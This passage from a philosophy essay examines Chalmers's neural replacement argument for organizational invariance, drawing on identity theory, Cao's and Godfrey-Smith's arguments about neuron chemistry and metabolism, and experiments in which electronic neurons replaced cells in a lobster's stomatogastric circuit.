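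Sharing literally every causal power is also too strict a requirement for belonging to the same neural type. No two neurons have exactly the same mass or give off exactly the same heat, so under this requirement each neuron would have a type to itself, and no two people could be in the same kind of pain. Sharing every power is therefore sufficient for belonging to the same type, but not necessary. The identity theorist already needs a shorter list of powers that qualify something for the relevant neural type, and a chip might have all of these without being a complete duplicate of the neuron.

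### A type wide enough for silicon

Shoemaker's work suggests how a property could have such a shorter list of powers. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* discusses his "Subset Account" of general properties and their more specific versions, such as red and scarlet. Roughly, being scarlet gives a thing all the powers that being red does, and more. Similarly, the powers that define a neural type could be a subset of each neuron's powers, and perhaps also of a chip's.

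Polger and Shapiro seem willing to allow this. In *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization*, Endicott says their test for multiple realization implies that a brain of neurons and a brain of computer chips would not be different realizations if both worked by the same mechanistic principles. Polger and Shapiro also argue that it begs the question to assume that a machine psychologically similar to us would have processing units that differed from our brains in relevant ways.

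Janet Levin, reviewing Polger and Shapiro's book in 2016, worries that this makes identity too easy to find. In one of her examples, experimenters redirected signals from ferrets' retinas to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could see, though less well than normal ones. Polger and Shapiro observe that the ferrets saw well to the extent that their auditory cortex had reorganized to resemble normal visual cortex, and conclude that the two tissues realize vision in the same way. Levin asks whether this shared structure is really physical or only psychofunctional, meaning that it consists in a role described by a psychological theory. The worry is greater for silicon. She argues that if electronic circuits can be relevantly similar to brains, the standard of similarity is so liberal that we may have multiple realization after all.

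The charge is that an identity theorist becomes a functionalist if she identifies pain with a neural type that includes both neurons and silicon chips. Neurons and chips seem to have only what they do in common, and a type whose members share only that is a functional type. She would therefore escape the counterexample only by adopting her opponents' view.

Weiskopf gives a reason to take the charge seriously. Shapiro had argued that anything with a humanlike mind must meet certain physical constraints, such as having sensory maps in the brain and receptors packed at varying densities. Weiskopf replies that many of these constraints are themselves organizational or functional, so we can't assume that everything that meets them is physically alike. He also distinguishes properties, which almost any meaningful predicate expresses, from kinds, which need a rich cluster of properties that occur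 together for a reason. A description that fits both neurons and chips is therefore easy to find, and doesn't show that they form a neural kind.

However, the charge relies on a sharp contrast between function and structure. William Lycan argued in 1987 that this contrast is relative to a level of description. In one example, a face recognizer contains an analyser, which contains a scanner, and so on down through a light meter to photosensitive chemicals. We can describe the scanner as part of the analyser's structure, or by the job its own parts enable it to do. Similarly, a neuron is part of a circuit's structure, but when we call a cell a neuron we also say something about what it does. If that were enough to make a kind functional, C-fibre firing would be a functional kind and the identity theorist would be a functionalist, even without the silicon replacement argument.

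Identity theorists reply that picking out a physical kind by its powers doesn't make it any less physical. Polger and Shapiro point out that J. J. C. Smart, one of the theory's founders, claimed that sensations are brain processes but made no further claim about the nature or function of those processes. Polger adds that neural variations may fall within a more general kind that is still neurobiological. Describing a kind in less detail doesn't change what it is. Polger and Shapiro remark that if water is H2O, it doesn't become multiply realizable because someone describes it as the stuff that fills the oceans.

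Polger and Shapiro's discussion of another of Putnam's examples helps to show how a physical kind can include several materials. A square peg one inch across will not fit through a round hole one inch across, and Putnam thought the explanation was the same whatever the peg was made of. Polger and Shapiro note that this is true only if the peg and the board are rigid, since a soft enough peg would squeeze through. Wood and steel can both be rigid. Rigidity is a power, roughly the power of a thing to keep its shape under pressure, but it is also an ordinary physical property.

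Shoemaker's theory further supports the identity theorist. If powers make every property what it is, they make mass and charge what they are too, and nobody concludes that mass is functional rather than physical. Kim's argument is also a problem for the functionalist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he argues that physicalists who accept multiple realizability must either deny that mental types make a causal difference or identify them with physical types. If the type shared by neurons and chips makes a causal difference, Kim would say that it is physical.

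I think the reply succeeds for some lists of powers and fails for others.

Suppose the list required only that a unit send a signal whenever enough of its inputs were active. A person with a flag could do that, and so could each citizen in Block's China thought experiment. An identity theorist who accepted this list would in effect be a functionalist.

Suppose the list required a unit to build up electric charge across a thin barrier and release it in a pulse of a certain strength and duration. Neurons do this, and some silicon circuits might, but people with flags don't. The type would include some silicon but exclude many systems with the same functional organization, so it would still conflict with the functionalist's claim that anything can play the role. If the list also required sodium ions to cross a fatty membrane, the chip would lack one of the powers that define the type, and the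 type would exclude silicon.

Levin might not accept the electrical list as a defence of the identity theory, since she raises her worry even for types that rest on very abstract physical properties. A functionalist could call neurons and circuits two realizers of one electrical role, while the identity theorist calls them two varieties of one physical kind. This difference may be verbal, but the two sides also have a substantive disagreement about whether a network of people with flags would be conscious if it had Dave's functional organization.

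To decide among such lists, we would need to know which neural kind pain is supposed to be. Endicott complains that Polger and Shapiro offer no specific identities, such as the older proposal that sharp pain is the activation of delta fibres, though he grants that finding them is a job for scientists. Without a specific identity, we can't tell whether a chip that isn't a complete duplicate belongs to Dave's neural type. The identity theorist also can't write the list to fit after learning whether Robot is conscious, because then no result could count against her theory.

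Her opponent has a similar obligation. To use a conscious Robot against the identity theory, he must show that its chips lack some power that defines the neural type. If he just assumes that the chips differ in type from neurons because they are made of silicon, he begs the question against her. But he makes that mistake in inferring something about the identity theory from Robot's consciousness, and Chalmers's seven steps don't include that inference.

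## A chip that cannot do what the neuron does

An identity theorist need not grant that silicon could do a neuron's work. If any chip in Robot can't do what the neuron it replaced did, Robot is not a functional isomorph of Dave, and the fading qualia argument doesn't apply to it. Premise 4 of the dilemma would establish this failure by a general rule that a part lacking any of the neuron's powers fails to preserve its function, but the corkscrews show that this rule is false. It might still be true, as a matter of biology and chemistry, that a neuron's function requires some powers that silicon can't have.

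Rosa Cao defends a claim of this kind in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She is a functionalist, so she thinks material matters only because a function limits which materials can perform it. Her example is the brain's colour. Being greyish pink is not one of the brain's functional properties, but plausibly no collection of green materials could do exactly what the brain's materials do. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate.

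Silicon might be ruled out in the same indirect way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, suggests that defenders of a biological view may regard carbon as the better building material because its bonds are stronger and its oxidation products are gases. A silicon duplicate of a human that breathed oxygen would exhale silicon dioxide, which is a solid at body temperature.

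### What neurons do besides firing

Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different creatures realize the same psychological properties in different physical ways. Cao replies that this was an empirical claim, and that it looks much less plausible after forty years of neuroscience. Neurons do a good deal more than add up their inputs and either fire or not. If that were all they did, Putnam's claim would seem safe, because many materials could do the same.

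When a neuron alters its own state, it also alters how it will respond to later inputs, so Cao counts such internal changes as part of its output. Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, notes that a neuron exposed repeatedly to the same stimulus behaves differently each time, and he regards this sensitivity to history as raw material for learning rather than noise. Dave arguably doesn't have to learn anything to see a red uniform for a moment, and Cao allows that we may perhaps ignore plasticity over a few hundred milliseconds, although adaptation and stability may depend on self-modification even then. Chalmers can't ignore plasticity as easily, because his isomorphs share all of Dave's behavioural dispositions, including his disposition to remember the score tomorrow.

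Neurons also respond to the products of metabolism. The molecule ATP carries energy inside cells and acts as a signal between them. Adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down, makes us drowsy, and coffee keeps us awake largely because caffeine blocks adenosine receptors.

Chalmers already agrees to replace glial cells if they help with processing, and the evidence that they do is fairly strong. Cao cites work showing that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly control some behaviours in living fruit flies, including the startle response. She also cites an experiment in which mice with human glial progenitor cells grafted into their forebrains learned better as adults. Her proposal with Chris Moore about blood is more speculative. Active brain regions receive more blood than many researchers think their metabolism requires, and according to the abstract on Stanford's page about Cao, the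 blood may also modulate neural activity, partly by delivering chemical messengers.

A neuron's behaviour also depends on its neighbours in slower ways. Cao points out that neurons grown in a dish carry unusual sets of receptors because they receive different growth factors from neurons in a living brain. This is a particular problem for the replacement series, because if the chips in Joe's head sent perfect electrical signals but no growth factors, the neurons beside them might gradually stop behaving like Dave's.

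The forum essay *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* adds to such lists computation within dendrites, electrical fields that couple neighbouring cells, possible quantum effects and extremely faint light emissions. However, a process counts against the chip only if it affects what the whole system is disposed to do. The astrocytes in the fruit flies meet this condition, but the role of quantum effects in behaviour is speculative.

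### Following one molecule

Nitric oxide is a useful example because it is a signal that ignores the brain's wiring. It works roughly as follows.

1. When a neuron is active, calcium enters it and switches on an enzyme that makes nitric oxide from oxygen and the amino acid arginine.
2. The molecule is small and uncharged, so it passes straight through the cell membrane. The neuron doesn't have to release it at a synapse.
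3. It spreads in all directions and enters nearby cells, including neurons that have no synapse with the one that made it, glial cells and the walls of blood vessels.
4. Inside a receiving cell it binds to another enzyme and starts a chain of reactions. In a neuron, these can change how readily the cell fires or how its synapses strengthen.
5. It soon reacts with other substances and disappears, so the signal stays local.

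Cao cites Steinert and colleagues, who call nitric oxide a volume transmitter, meaning that it acts throughout a region of tissue. Cao also cites Garthwaite and colleagues, who report that nitric oxide carries signals from blood vessels to nerve fibres.

Chalmers equips his chip with transducers for electrical signals and ions. Nitric oxide is neither, so an engineer would have to add to the design. To take the neuron's place in this exchange, the chip would need:

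- a supply of nitric oxide, either from a store or from a means of making it;
- an outlet that releases it in the right amounts over the right parts of the surface, because a single nozzle would produce a different pattern of concentrations;
- a detector that is fast and sensitive enough to register what the neighbours release;
- a body that the gas can pass through, or a mechanism with the same effect;
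- rules for changing its own later responses in the way the gas would have changed the neuron's.

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. Imagine three patches of tissue in a row, and let c_k(t) be the concentration of nitric oxide in patch k at time t. A simple model of how it spreads is:

c_k(t+1) = c_k(t) + d × Σ [c_j(t) − c_k(t)] + r_k(t) − u_k(t)

The sum is over the patches j next to k, d is the rate of exchange between neighbours, r_k is the amount that cells in the patch release, and u_k is the amount that disappears. Suppose d is 0.25, the middle of three patches starts with 8 units, the others start with none, and nothing is released or lost afterwards. The patches hold 2, 4 and 2 units after one step, and 2.5, 3 and 2.5 after two. If a solid chip fills the right-hand patch, the other two hold 2 and 6 units after one step, and 3 and 5 after two. By the second step, the cell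 on the left receives more of the signal than it would without the chip, although it has no connection to the chip and the chip has sent nothing. In real tissue the gas could flow round a single chip, so the effect would be small, but billions of chips replace neurons over the series.

No law of nature obviously forbids any item on the list. Engineers already build artificial neurons that work with chemical signals, such as the one Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *A chemically mediated artificial neuron*. But nitric oxide is one signal among many, and Cao's argument concerns the combination. An engineer who has a wide choice of materials for a part that does one job has much less choice if the part must do dozens of interlocking jobs at once, in the space and at the speed of a cell.

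She could avoid some of the chemistry by calculating it. The equation above doesn't require a gas, so the chips inside a large silicon region could store the concentration in each patch as a number and update it at every step. The patches would then be extra components in the functional organization. The Neuron Doctrine is the view that electrical impulses are the only brain activity we need to explain cognition. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* makes the general point that someone who rejects this doctrine may only be adding constraints on which algorithms could realize consciousness, not objecting to digital consciousness itself.

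Cao replies that computation may be universal in theory, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of it. If the simulation is many orders of magnitude less efficient than the original, the laws of nature may rule out running it in the time and space available. Speed matters because timing is part of behaviour, and a Robot that took a year to cheer at a basket would not share Dave's dispositions. Cao's reply is strong if the chip has to track individual molecules, but weaker if a few concentrations are enough. Which of these the chip has to track depends on the level of detail at which we describe the neuron.

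Calculation also helps less in the middle of the series than at the end. An all-silicon brain needs no nitric oxide inside it, but a half-silicon brain needs the real gas wherever chips and neurons meet. The chemical demands are therefore greatest for systems like Joe, on which Chalmers's case against fading qualia depends.

### Metabolism

Godfrey-Smith uses nitric oxide to support a broader claim, that the brain's information processing isn't sharply separate from its metabolism. Metabolism is the chemistry by which a living thing uses energy and raw materials to stay organized instead of decaying. It happens in water, at a scale of nanometres, where matter doesn't behave as it does in familiar machines. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the forces on a cell's working parts are much stronger than the forces those parts can exert. A cell works by biasing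 the resulting random motion so that, on average, it goes in a useful direction.

He finds the beginnings of cognition in the same processes. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemical levels around it with those of a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives it a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera has, because the camera also senses and computes but doesn't maintain itself. He concludes that we have no reason to believe that computers of the kind usually proposed could have subjective experience relevantly similar to ours. Like Cao, he rejects multiple realizability but remains a functionalist, so he isn't claiming that a system could do everything a brain does and still lack such experience because of what it was made of.

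For the replacement argument, however, we have to distinguish two functions of a neuron's metabolism. It keeps the cell alive, and it produces and responds to signals such as nitric oxide and adenosine. A battery-powered chip with suitable chemical stores and detectors could send and respond to these signals without a metabolism. Unlike a neuron, it would not repair a membrane, because it would have none, but neighbouring cells would still receive the same signals.

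A critic might insist that self-maintenance matters to experience even when it doesn't affect the signals. The chip could then preserve Dave's behavioural dispositions but not his experience, and Chalmers's steps 3 to 6 are meant to make that possibility implausible. So metabolism can keep a silicon system outside the argument's scope only to the extent that it affects behaviour.

Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith doesn't succeed in making sense of experience in terms of metabolism, largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules. Even if Rosenberg is right, nitric oxide would still have its signalling role, and the objection to the silicon chip depends mainly on that role.

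### The charge of circularity

Some critics go further and say this biology shows that the argument is circular. They argue that Chalmers assumes in step 2 that neurons and chips are interchangeable, which is what he had to demonstrate. On their view, he assumes organizational invariance for single cells in order to prove it for whole brains.

Step 2 assumes that a digital replacement preserves the behaviour of the whole system as well as that of the individual neuron. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists this as a premise of the thought experiment. Whether the premise is circular depends on what "interchangeable" means.

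If "interchangeable" means that the chip contributes to experience just as the neuron did, the premise assumes the conclusion. But Chalmers doesn't assume this. He supposes that silicon is the wrong material for experience and tries to derive something incredible from that. If "interchangeable" means only that the chip preserves the pattern of signals, and so the behaviour of the whole system, the premise isn't about experience, and people can accept it while rejecting the conclusion. John Searle described a patient whose behaviour stays the same throughout the replacement while his experience shrinks to nothing. Searle may be wrong about how minds work, but he could grant that the chips preserve behaviour without believing that silicon systems are conscious.

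An identity theorist could also have independent grounds for accepting the premise, such as the working electronic neurons that experimenters have connected to living circuits, or a detailed engineering study. Neither would require her to give up her theory first, so step 2 doesn't beg the question against her by the definition adopted at the outset. However, Chalmers asserts the step on slight evidence, which is a serious fault in an argument about what the laws of nature allow. To remedy it, he needs facts about neurons, but he can keep the form of his argument.

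### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers considers the objection that neural replacement is science fiction. He replies that it may be technologically impossible, but we have no reason to think it would violate the laws of nature. We already have prosthetic arms and legs, and in 1995 he expected prosthetic eyes in the foreseeable future, so he sees no reason a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle.

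This is the weakest of his replies. An artificial leg only has to bear weight and bend, and nobody expects it to make blood cells as the bones of a living leg do. But the prosthetic neuron has to reproduce everything that affects the system's behavioural dispositions. And Cao and Godfrey-Smith argue that chemistry, together with limits of size and speed, may make such a part impossible, not just beyond present technology.

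Chalmers then supposes that there is some such obstacle, for instance that a silicon replacement doesn't have enough room to do its work. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* describes a version of the replacement that partly avoids this problem. Tiny devices in the brain digitize each neuron's inputs, send them to an external computer that simulates the neuron, and pass the results on to other neurons. The computing then happens outside the skull, but the devices would still have to sense and release nitric oxide locally.

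Chalmers's own answer is more general. He says gradual replacement must surely be possible between some pairs of systems. It would be arbitrary to accept organizational invariance for those pairs and reject it for all others. An objector who rejects it for those pairs too must have a deeper objection than feasibility.

The strength of this answer depends on which pairs are possible. If one pair consisted of a brain and a system of a quite different physical kind, the identity theorist would have trouble explaining why the obstacle to silicon should matter. But if Cao is right, the only possible pairs may be living brains whose cells differ slightly in chemistry. The identity theorist can accept that experience stays the same within each pair because the two brains' states belong to the same neural type. She has a principled reason for stopping there, and Chalmers would need a further argument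 to show that organization, rather than the shared type, keeps the experience constant.

His last reply is to the suggestion that no silicon chip could perform even a neuron's local function, perhaps because that function is uncomputable. He thinks there is little evidence for this. Cao's objection is different, since she can allow that a computer could calculate a neuron's behaviour in principle and still deny that one could do it fast enough in the space available. But his main answer, that silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle if they can't do what neurons do, also covers her case. He gives the same kind of answer to Searle's suggestion that the patient might slowly become paralysed. A paralysed patient isn't a functional isomorph, so the case isn't a counterexample to the principle.

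### A principle that may cover no silicon

This reply works because organizational invariance is a conditional claim about what a functional isomorph of Dave would experience. It leaves open what such an isomorph could be made of.

A similar claim is that any two keys of exactly the same shape open the same locks. If a locksmith discovers that jelly can't hold the shape of a key, he has shown that the claim will never apply to keys made of jelly, but he hasn't refuted it.

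Cao therefore says that everything in her discussion of neural replacement is compatible with organizational invariance. She asks whether different physical systems can share the brain's organization, which the principle leaves open. Mogensen makes the same observation about Cao and Godfrey-Smith. He himself challenges the conditional and takes no position on whether inorganic isomorphs are possible.

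Mogensen notes that someone could accept that an all-silicon isomorph of the brain is possible and still doubt that single neurons can be replaced along the way. The nitric oxide example shows how they might be right, because only the mixed systems need chips that exchange gas with living cells. This would leave a gap in the argument, since the principle would apply to Robot but no series would lead from Dave to him. There would then be no Joe whose mistaken judgments could count against the view that Robot lacks experience.

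Chalmers could replace larger pieces of the brain at each step, leaving fewer surfaces where silicon and living tissue meet. But the larger the pieces, the less implausible it is that experience would stop between one step and the next. It would be much less strange if replacing half the cortex ended someone's experience than if replacing one neuron did.

If no silicon isomorph is possible, Chalmers keeps his principle but loses the interesting conclusion that a silicon system with the right functional organization would be conscious. The principle would then imply only that brains with the same fine-grained organization have the same experiences, which an identity theorist can largely accept. Functionalists would gain something, however, because the same constraints could rule out the odd cases that critics use against them. Cao applies these constraints to Blockhead, an imaginary machine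 that converses by looking up its replies in a vast table. She argues that Blockhead has no mental states because, given the laws of nature, no such machine could have the right functional organization. The population of China example may fail for a similar reason, since people passing messages could hardly keep up with the chemistry of a brain.

The identity theorist avoids the counterexample, but that isn't evidence for her theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Cao with Shapiro and Polger among those who question whether multiple realization is as widespread as philosophers have assumed. Yet Cao denies that hers is a brute identity theory, and observes that functionalists and identity theorists might agree about which actual systems have minds but give different reasons. Both could deny that a silicon Robot is conscious, the functionalist because it lacks Dave's organization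 and the identity theorist because it lacks his neural states, so the Robot's failure would not show which of them had the right reason.

Cao's escape also depends on how much of the brain's chemistry silicon would have to reproduce. She doubts only that silicon could perform the whole range of functions that make up an organism's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, since models of some of these have already had striking success.

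## Electronic neurons in a lobster's stomach circuit

Electronic devices, like living cells, can keep up a rhythm. In 1999, physicists and biologists at the University of California, San Diego, disabled a neuron in a small circuit from a California spiny lobster and connected an electronic device in its place. The device's parts came from Radio Shack and cost $7.50 (UCSD 1999). It plainly lacked most of the neuron's causal powers. According to premise 4 of the dilemma, a chip that lacks any of the neuron's powers does not preserve its function. If the device did the neuron's job anyway, that premise is false as it stands.

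### A circuit of fourteen cells

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of nerve cells that controls the lobster's stomach. Fourteen of its neurons form the pyloric circuit, which drives muscles near the back of the stomach. According to the University of Hawaii's *Overview of the Stomatogastric Nervous System*, these muscles work valves and sieve plates that apparently sift food particles. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* describes the circuit's three-phase rhythm in crabs, which have the same core circuit.

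1. The anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst of spikes together. Electrical junctions join these three cells, so current flows directly from one to another. They set the pace for the rest and inhibit the other cells while they fire.
2. When the burst ends, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron rebounds from the inhibition and fires.
3. The pyloric (PY) neurons rebound more slowly and fire last, and then the AB and PD neurons start again.

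The individual cells are less regular than the rhythm. Henry Abarbanel, one of the leaders of the San Diego group, reported in *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons* (2000) that each neuron is a chaotic oscillator, meaning that it follows definite rules but never quite repeats itself. On his account, the regular rhythm comes from the cells' effects on one another. A replacement therefore has to be irregular when alone and settle into the rhythm when the other cells act on it, which a metronome would not do.

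### Three equations

A detailed description of a living neuron involves hundreds of variables. But the group's recordings suggested that three to five were enough to describe how an isolated cell's voltage varies. They therefore used a model that James Hindmarsh and Malcolm Rose had devised in 1984, which replaces the complicated behaviour of the cell's ion channels with simple polynomials. In the three-variable version, which the 1999 device solved, the equations are:

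dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ[S(x + h) − z]

Here x is the voltage across the cell's membrane, y is a fast current, z is a slow current and I is a steady input. The other letters are constants. The first two equations produce spikes, and the third groups the spikes into bursts. While the cell is spiking, x is often high, so z rises slowly towards a high target, S(x + h). Because z is subtracted in the first equation, it eventually lowers the voltage enough to stop the spikes. The target then falls, z decreases and another burst begins.

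Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the constants for a later version of the device. With S = 3.966 and h = 1.605, the target for z is about 10.3 when x is 1, and zero when x is −1.605. Since μ is 0.00215, z moves only about 0.2% of the way to its target in each unit of time, so a burst can contain many spikes. This version also has a fourth, even slower variable, which represents processes such as the exchange of calcium between the cell's internal stores and the surrounding fluid, and makes the bursts vary in length.

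The device is an analog circuit whose voltages rise and fall according to these equations. Amplifiers add and integrate the voltages, and other components multiply them, with a tolerance of about 5 per cent. Pinto and colleagues chose this over a digital computer because digital integration was slow and would have needed converters between the computer and the cells. Even neurons from the same structure can have considerably different waveforms, so the experimenters also added an amplifier that could stretch or shrink parts of the output, which let them adjust the device to resemble a particular cell.

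### Replacing the pacemaker

Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the replacement experiment in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. The team explained in an account for the American Physical Society that, without the damaged neuron, the intact ones oscillated irregularly and produced signals the muscles could not have used. The circuit's natural activity returned once the electronic and living neurons were acting on each other. Abarbanel told UCSD that the team had "created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it". Selverston and colleagues (2000), in *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, also report that electronic neurons restored patterns that removing key cells had disabled.

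According to UCSD's announcement, the entire network returned to normal. Pinto and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on the original experiment, give a narrower description, in which the device replaced the AB neuron in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. On that description, the device took over AB's part in the three-cell pacemaker, and the experiment did not test whether it could also inhibit the LP and PY neurons as AB does.

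Their own experiment with the four-variable device shows how the coupling worked. They removed the ganglion from the lobster, pinned it in a dish of saline and cut the nerve that brings activating signals from other ganglia. They used a drug, picrotoxin, to block the chemical synapses through which the rest of the circuit acts on the pacemaker. They then put two glass microelectrodes into one PD neuron, one to record its voltage and the other to inject a current proportional to the difference between the cell's voltage and the device's. The device received an equal and opposite current. This arrangement imitates an electrical junction between two neurons. The AB neuron stayed in place this time, so the device was an extra cell.

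Without the connection, the device and the PD neuron burst independently. With positive coupling, which is the natural kind, their bursts coincided but their individual spikes did not. With strong enough negative coupling, which does not occur in nature, they burst alternately. Pairs of living neurons and pairs of electronic neurons behave in the same general way.

Two electronic neurons allowed finer measurements. They were nearly independent at a coupling strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the strongest positive coupling. Between 0.3 and 0.8 their bursts became regular and synchronized, and towards the upper end of that range the spikes did too. Above 0.8 they remained synchronized but became chaotic again. A part that works at one coupling strength may therefore behave differently at another. Pinto and colleagues found excellent qualitative agreement with their earlier data from living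 pairs, but those data covered fewer coupling strengths, and nobody had yet confirmed the finer details in living cells.

UCSD said the next step would be to replace the neurons gradually with electronic ones, creating a small replacement series. A later study, *A network of electronic neural oscillators reproduces the dynamics of the periodically forced pyloric pacemaker group*, compared a network of three electronic neurons with the biological system and found similar synchronized bursting. This network is the closest the lobster work comes to an all-electronic Robot, but it corresponds only to the pacemaker.

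### Other hybrid circuits

Others had connected living and artificial neurons before the San Diego group did. In *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system*, Yarom (1991) coupled four electronic oscillators to a neuron in a slice of brain tissue. In *Analog circuits emulating biological neurons in real-time experiments*, Laflaquiere, Le Masson and colleagues (1997) connected an analog neuron to living cells from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion.

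At a conference in 1992, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues presented a version in which the artificial neuron was a computer simulation. *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* describes a model of the LP neuron running on a signal-processing board in a Macintosh. Unlike the Hindmarsh-Rose model, it represented the cell's sodium, calcium and potassium currents separately. The board used 10 to 15 differential equations to calculate the model's voltage every 0.7 milliseconds, and an amplifier injected the corresponding synaptic current into a living PD neuron. The experimenters adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the real LP neuron, which was still active.

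They then strengthened one of the model's currents, which switches on when the cell's voltage becomes very negative. The model fired more spikes in each burst, and these inhibited the PD neuron for longer and lengthened the whole cycle. The effect of this small change gives the identity theorist some support, because it shows that omitting or misjudging a property inside the neuron can change what the neuron contributes. But premise 4 requires that every missing power have such a consequence, and the much simpler San Diego device had no separate ion currents.

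In *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003) compared a neuron with its substitute more directly. The leech's P neuron responds to pressure on the skin and excites another neuron, AP. They stimulated the P neuron and an electronic device in turn, using trains of pulses lasting 7 milliseconds each. When the device was properly adjusted, AP produced the same number of spikes at the same times in both cases. AP's responses to both also changed similarly when they altered its voltage. This is good evidence that the device matched P's effect on AP. But the pulses were electrical, so the experiment didn't test the P neuron's response to pressure, which is its main function in a living leech.

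These comparisons were also brief. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder found that a living circuit can go on reacting to an artificial cell for hours. They added a model neuron to the lobster's pyloric circuit using the dynamic clamp, a technique in which a computer measures a cell's voltage and injects the current that an imaginary synapse or ion channel would have produced. The model neuron slowed the rhythm at first, but over several hours the living part of the circuit increased its own frequency. This change reversed when they disconnected the model.

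Prinz and Marder added a neuron rather than replacing one, but their result matters for replacement in two ways. First, if the rhythm looks normal several hours after a replacement, that may be partly because neighbouring cells have compensated for a poor substitute. Second, if AB and PD neurons also adjust in this way, they can do something the San Diego device cannot. The slowest process in its four-variable version takes only about three times as long as a burst, and the experimenters set its constants by hand. A test lasting a few minutes would not reveal this difference.

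### Simulating a neuron and duplicating one

Electronic neurons have since come closer to living ones. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon circuit that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex, although its voltages were about ten times larger. The Scientist's *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns* reports that in 2019 Alain Nogaret and colleagues produced silicon circuits that accurately mimic the electrical properties of nerve cells. In 2020 Keene and colleagues connected an organic device directly to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection, as can happen at a natural synapse.

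*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* discusses several of these devices and considers when such hardware duplicates part of a brain and when it only simulates it. Searle had written of machines with the same causal powers as brains. The paper argues that this requirement, taken literally, is too strict, because a duplicate of a Chinese speaker's brain would need all her memories, and nobody needs those to understand Chinese. Its own account starts from scientific models, each of which consists of some mathematics, a statement of which measurable property each variable represents, and a statement of which causal processes the equations describe. The same mathematics can belong to different models, as when physicists use Kepler's equations for both planets and the electron in a hydrogen atom.

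A system simulates a neuron, relative to a model of the neuron, if the system's measurable properties correspond to the model's mathematical states. To duplicate the neuron, the system must also have the properties that the model's variables represent and work by the causal processes that the model describes. An artificial heart actually pumps blood, so it can duplicate a heart without belonging to the same natural kind.

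By this standard, the San Diego device seems to be a simulation of the AB neuron relative to the Hindmarsh-Rose model. In both the device and the cell, x is a voltage. But y and z represent currents in the cell, and in the device they are voltages. Amplifiers change them, instead of ions crossing a membrane. The device could still take the neuron's place because it delivered a real current to real cells. Relative to a simpler model that mentions only voltages and the current flowing between cells, the device might count as a duplicate.

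The identity theorist can use this account to draw up her shorter list of powers, once she says which model of the neuron captures the kind she identifies with pain. She can also cite Mazviita Chirimuuta, who objects to Chalmers that anything perfectly equivalent to a neuron in its inputs and outputs would have to be more like a duplicate of it. The lobster experiment doesn't refute Chirimuuta, because the device only had to be good enough to restore a rhythm, and nobody showed that it was a perfect equivalent.

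### Which function the device preserved

Restoring the rhythm refutes premise 4 if the function in question is the AB neuron's contribution to the pacemaker. The device had no membrane or metabolism and released none of the chemical signals that neurons use, yet the rhythm came back. Aliaga and colleagues similarly take the San Diego results to suggest that one can reproduce some of the behaviour of a cell's circuit without reproducing all of the cell's biology.

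An identity theorist can answer that the AB neuron has other functions, and she would be right that Chalmers needs a chip that preserves every function that affects behaviour. In a living lobster, the pyloric circuit has to change its rhythm in response to signals from other ganglia. Pinto and colleagues had cut the nerve that carries activating signals from those ganglia, so their recordings don't show how the device would have responded to those signals. Nor did anyone put the repaired circuit back into a lobster to test whether it could process food. But the identity theorist's answer restricts premise 4 to powers that affect behaviour, so she has to identify one that the device lacks.

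The experiments give her independent grounds to accept a small part of Chalmers's step 2, namely that electronics can sometimes do a neuron's work among living neurons. But the experimenters measured only voltages and the timing of bursts, so their results are no evidence that replacement preserves experience. Nobody has shown that a lobster's stomatogastric ganglion has experiences even when all its neurons are alive.

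## A chip that keeps only the powers that matter to behaviour

The lobster device had to restore one rhythm, whereas Chalmers's chip has to preserve everything that affects what Dave is disposed to do. The chip may still lack powers that Dave's behaviour doesn't depend on, and the dilemma doesn't cover that case.

### How the chip works

Chalmers requires only that the chip have the right input/output function, so the parts between its transducers need not resemble the inside of a neuron. The chip might just store a larger number when the neuron's voltage would have risen.

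When a second, neighbouring neuron becomes a chip, he replaces the transducers between the two chips with a standard digital connection. In Robot, the only transducers left connect the system to its body.

This affects what "function" can mean. Suppose neuron 12 excites neuron 13 by releasing glutamate, a common chemical transmitter. The chip that replaces neuron 12 must also release glutamate until neuron 13 is replaced by a chip. After that, chip 12 can send a string of digits instead without changing anything the system does. Chalmers counts it as performing the neuron's function both before and after this change. It keeps its place in the pattern of dependence, because its states still depend on the same components and the same components still depend on it. Someone who thinks that releasing glutamate is part of neuron 12's function is using the word in a different sense.

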